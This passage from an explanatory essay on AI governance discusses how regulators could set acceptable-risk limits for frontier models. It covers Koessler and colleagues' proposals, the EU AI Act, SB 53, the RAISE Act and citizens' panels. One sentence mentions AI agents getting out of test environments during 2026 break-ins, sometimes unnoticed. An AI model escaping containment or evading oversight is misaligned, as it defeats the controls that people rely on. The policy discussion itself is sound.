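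Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk thresholds mainly to help choose capability thresholds. Suppose a regulator decides that a model may add at most one in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills thousands. Analysts then work through the steps where a model could contribute to such an attack. If they expect ten groups to try each year, the model may raise each group's chance of success by at most about one in 100,000. Biologists must then judge which abilities would help that much, such as correcting a beginner's mistakes in the laboratory. Those abilities become the capability threshold, and a company can test for them.

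The weak point is the estimate of how many groups would try. If 100 tried instead of ten, the same model would add a risk of one in 1,000, and the capability threshold would be ten times too loose. For this reason, Koessler and colleagues want risk estimates to inform decisions but not determine them. A company that exceeded a risk threshold might have to do more tests or notify the regulator, which could have the power to stop the release.

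Unlike the companies' present frameworks, the calculation would show everyone the assumption of ten groups, so an intelligence agency that knew of 100 could correct it. It would also let a regulator check whether a company was treating cyberattacks as strictly as biological ones.

A strict limit gives companies a reason to produce low estimates, as Boeing's case suggests. Koessler and colleagues propose splitting the estimate among several assessors. For example, one could estimate the chance that attackers obtain a pathogen and another the chance that they manage to release it. This makes it harder for any one assessor to steer the result. Regulators could also make their own estimates, if they can hire skilled enough people.

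Borrowing a limit from another industry would be hard. If the Dutch formula were extended to the death of everyone alive, it would give a yearly limit of about one in 64 billion trillion, which no analysis could confirm. Maritime regulators instead worked out how much benefit aviation provided for each death, using company revenues to measure the benefit, and applied the same ratio to ships. Koessler and colleagues object that revenue would leave out many of AI's benefits, such as scientific advances. A regulator would have to estimate those benefits directly, probably with a lot of input from the companies.

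The estimates should improve with experience. Koessler and colleagues recommend collecting data on near misses and small-scale harm, and the break-ins of 2026 have supplied some. These data provide evidence about how often AI agents get out of a test environment and how quickly anyone notices, but much less about the chance of a disaster that kills millions. Companies do not have good estimates either, so the lack of them is no reason to let companies set the limit.

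### What AI laws require

Governments have begun to regulate frontier AI, but the main measures in Europe and the United States still let each company set its own limit on acceptable risk. The measures differ in what an authority can do if it disagrees with that limit.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. Koessler and colleagues point out that the developers' measures must be proportionate to the severity and probability of the harm, which implies some idea of how much risk is too much. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can comply. A company that signs it must divide each serious risk into levels, usually according to what the model can do, and explain how it decides which are acceptable. If the risk is not acceptable, the company may not go ahead until it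 has reduced the risk. Most of the leading American developers signed, though Meta refused and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

The European Commission does not set the levels, but the Act lets it fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and order the developer to restrict or withdraw a model. The Commission could therefore reject a company's limit as too loose, but in practice it would have to explain why without having published a limit of its own.

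California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident. Each company chooses the thresholds it will use to judge whether a model could pose such a risk. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation, such as breaking a promise in the framework, but a company that promises little is less likely to commit that kind of violation.

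New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar in this respect. The version that the legislature passed in 2025 would have forbidden a developer to release a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban. California's legislature had passed a similar ban in 2024, in a bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. Neither ban set a numerical limit on risk, but both would have let a court, rather than the company, make the final decision about what was unreasonable.

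In September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord on superintelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covered internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. Under the reported terms, an auditor could check whether a company had followed its own rules, but each company would still decide how much risk was acceptable.

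| Measure | Who chooses the acceptable level | What an outsider can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | The company, which must justify it | The Commission can fine the company or withdraw the model |
| California's SB 53 | The company, which must publish it | The state can seek penalties if the company breaks its promises |
| New York's RAISE Act | The company, which must publish it | The state can seek penalties from January 2027 |
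| White House accord | The company | An auditor can check its controls |

The European arrangement is closest to Preventor's proposal for Norwegian oil, in which the company suggests a limit and the authority may refuse it. The American laws are closer to Norway's current system, except that Norway's regulator also sets a few limits itself.

Requiring every company to publish its thresholds would still help, because journalists and researchers could compare them, and a company with much looser ones might be embarrassed into tightening them. But comparison is less useful if all the thresholds are too loose.

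### Asking the people at risk

Koessler and colleagues call for a discussion about how much AI risk society is willing to accept. Opinion polls show that people want more control, but not where they would set the limit. Gallup found in 2025 that 80 per cent of Americans would keep rules on AI safety even if this slowed development. In a survey of 2,000 Americans that the Future of Life Institute published the same year, 64 per cent said that superhuman AI should never be built, or not until it is proven safe. The institute campaigns for such restrictions, so its wording may have influenced the answers. "Proven safe" could also mean a risk of one in 100 to one person and one in a billion to another.

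Asking people directly for a number might not help, because they find very small probabilities hard to judge. In surveys, they often offer to pay about the same for a large reduction in risk as for a small one. Britain has relied on such surveys anyway. Its figure of about £2 million for preventing a death, used earlier to judge the chlorine works' valve, comes largely from interviews with 167 people in 1997. Critics have reasonably asked whether that is enough public input to guide safety decisions for the whole country.

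A panel that meets for several days can do better, because its members can question experts and change their minds. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which decides what drugs the English health service should pay for, set up a Citizens Council of 30 members of the public in 2002. The council advised on questions of value, such as whether a patient's age should matter, rather than on how well drugs worked. This division of labour would suit AI too. Specialists could estimate what a model might do, and a panel could consider how much danger is worth accepting in return for new medicines.

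A panel would find it easier to make comparisons than to invent a number for the acceptable risk. Its members might say whether AI should be as safe as flying or as nuclear power, whether a disaster that kills a million people is worse than a million separate deaths, and how much longer they would wait for a cure if the delay halved the chance of a disaster. A regulator could then work out a limit from the answers and publish the calculation. If the members found the result absurd, they could revise their answers.

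A panel has no power unless someone gives it some. When most of the Citizens Council supported spending extra to save people in immediate danger of death, the institute declined to adopt the principle. If an AI company paid for the panel, the company could also choose the questions and the experts, and decide whether to publish the answers. The regulator should therefore run the panel, and should be required to reply publicly if it rejects the advice.

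Most of the people an AI catastrophe would endanger live outside the regulator's country, so a national panel would leave them out. A global panel could include them. In 2021, the organisers of the Global Assembly chose 100 people by lottery, roughly in proportion to where the world's population lives, to discuss climate change. The assembly presented a declaration at the UN climate conference in Glasgow, but no government had agreed to be bound by it.
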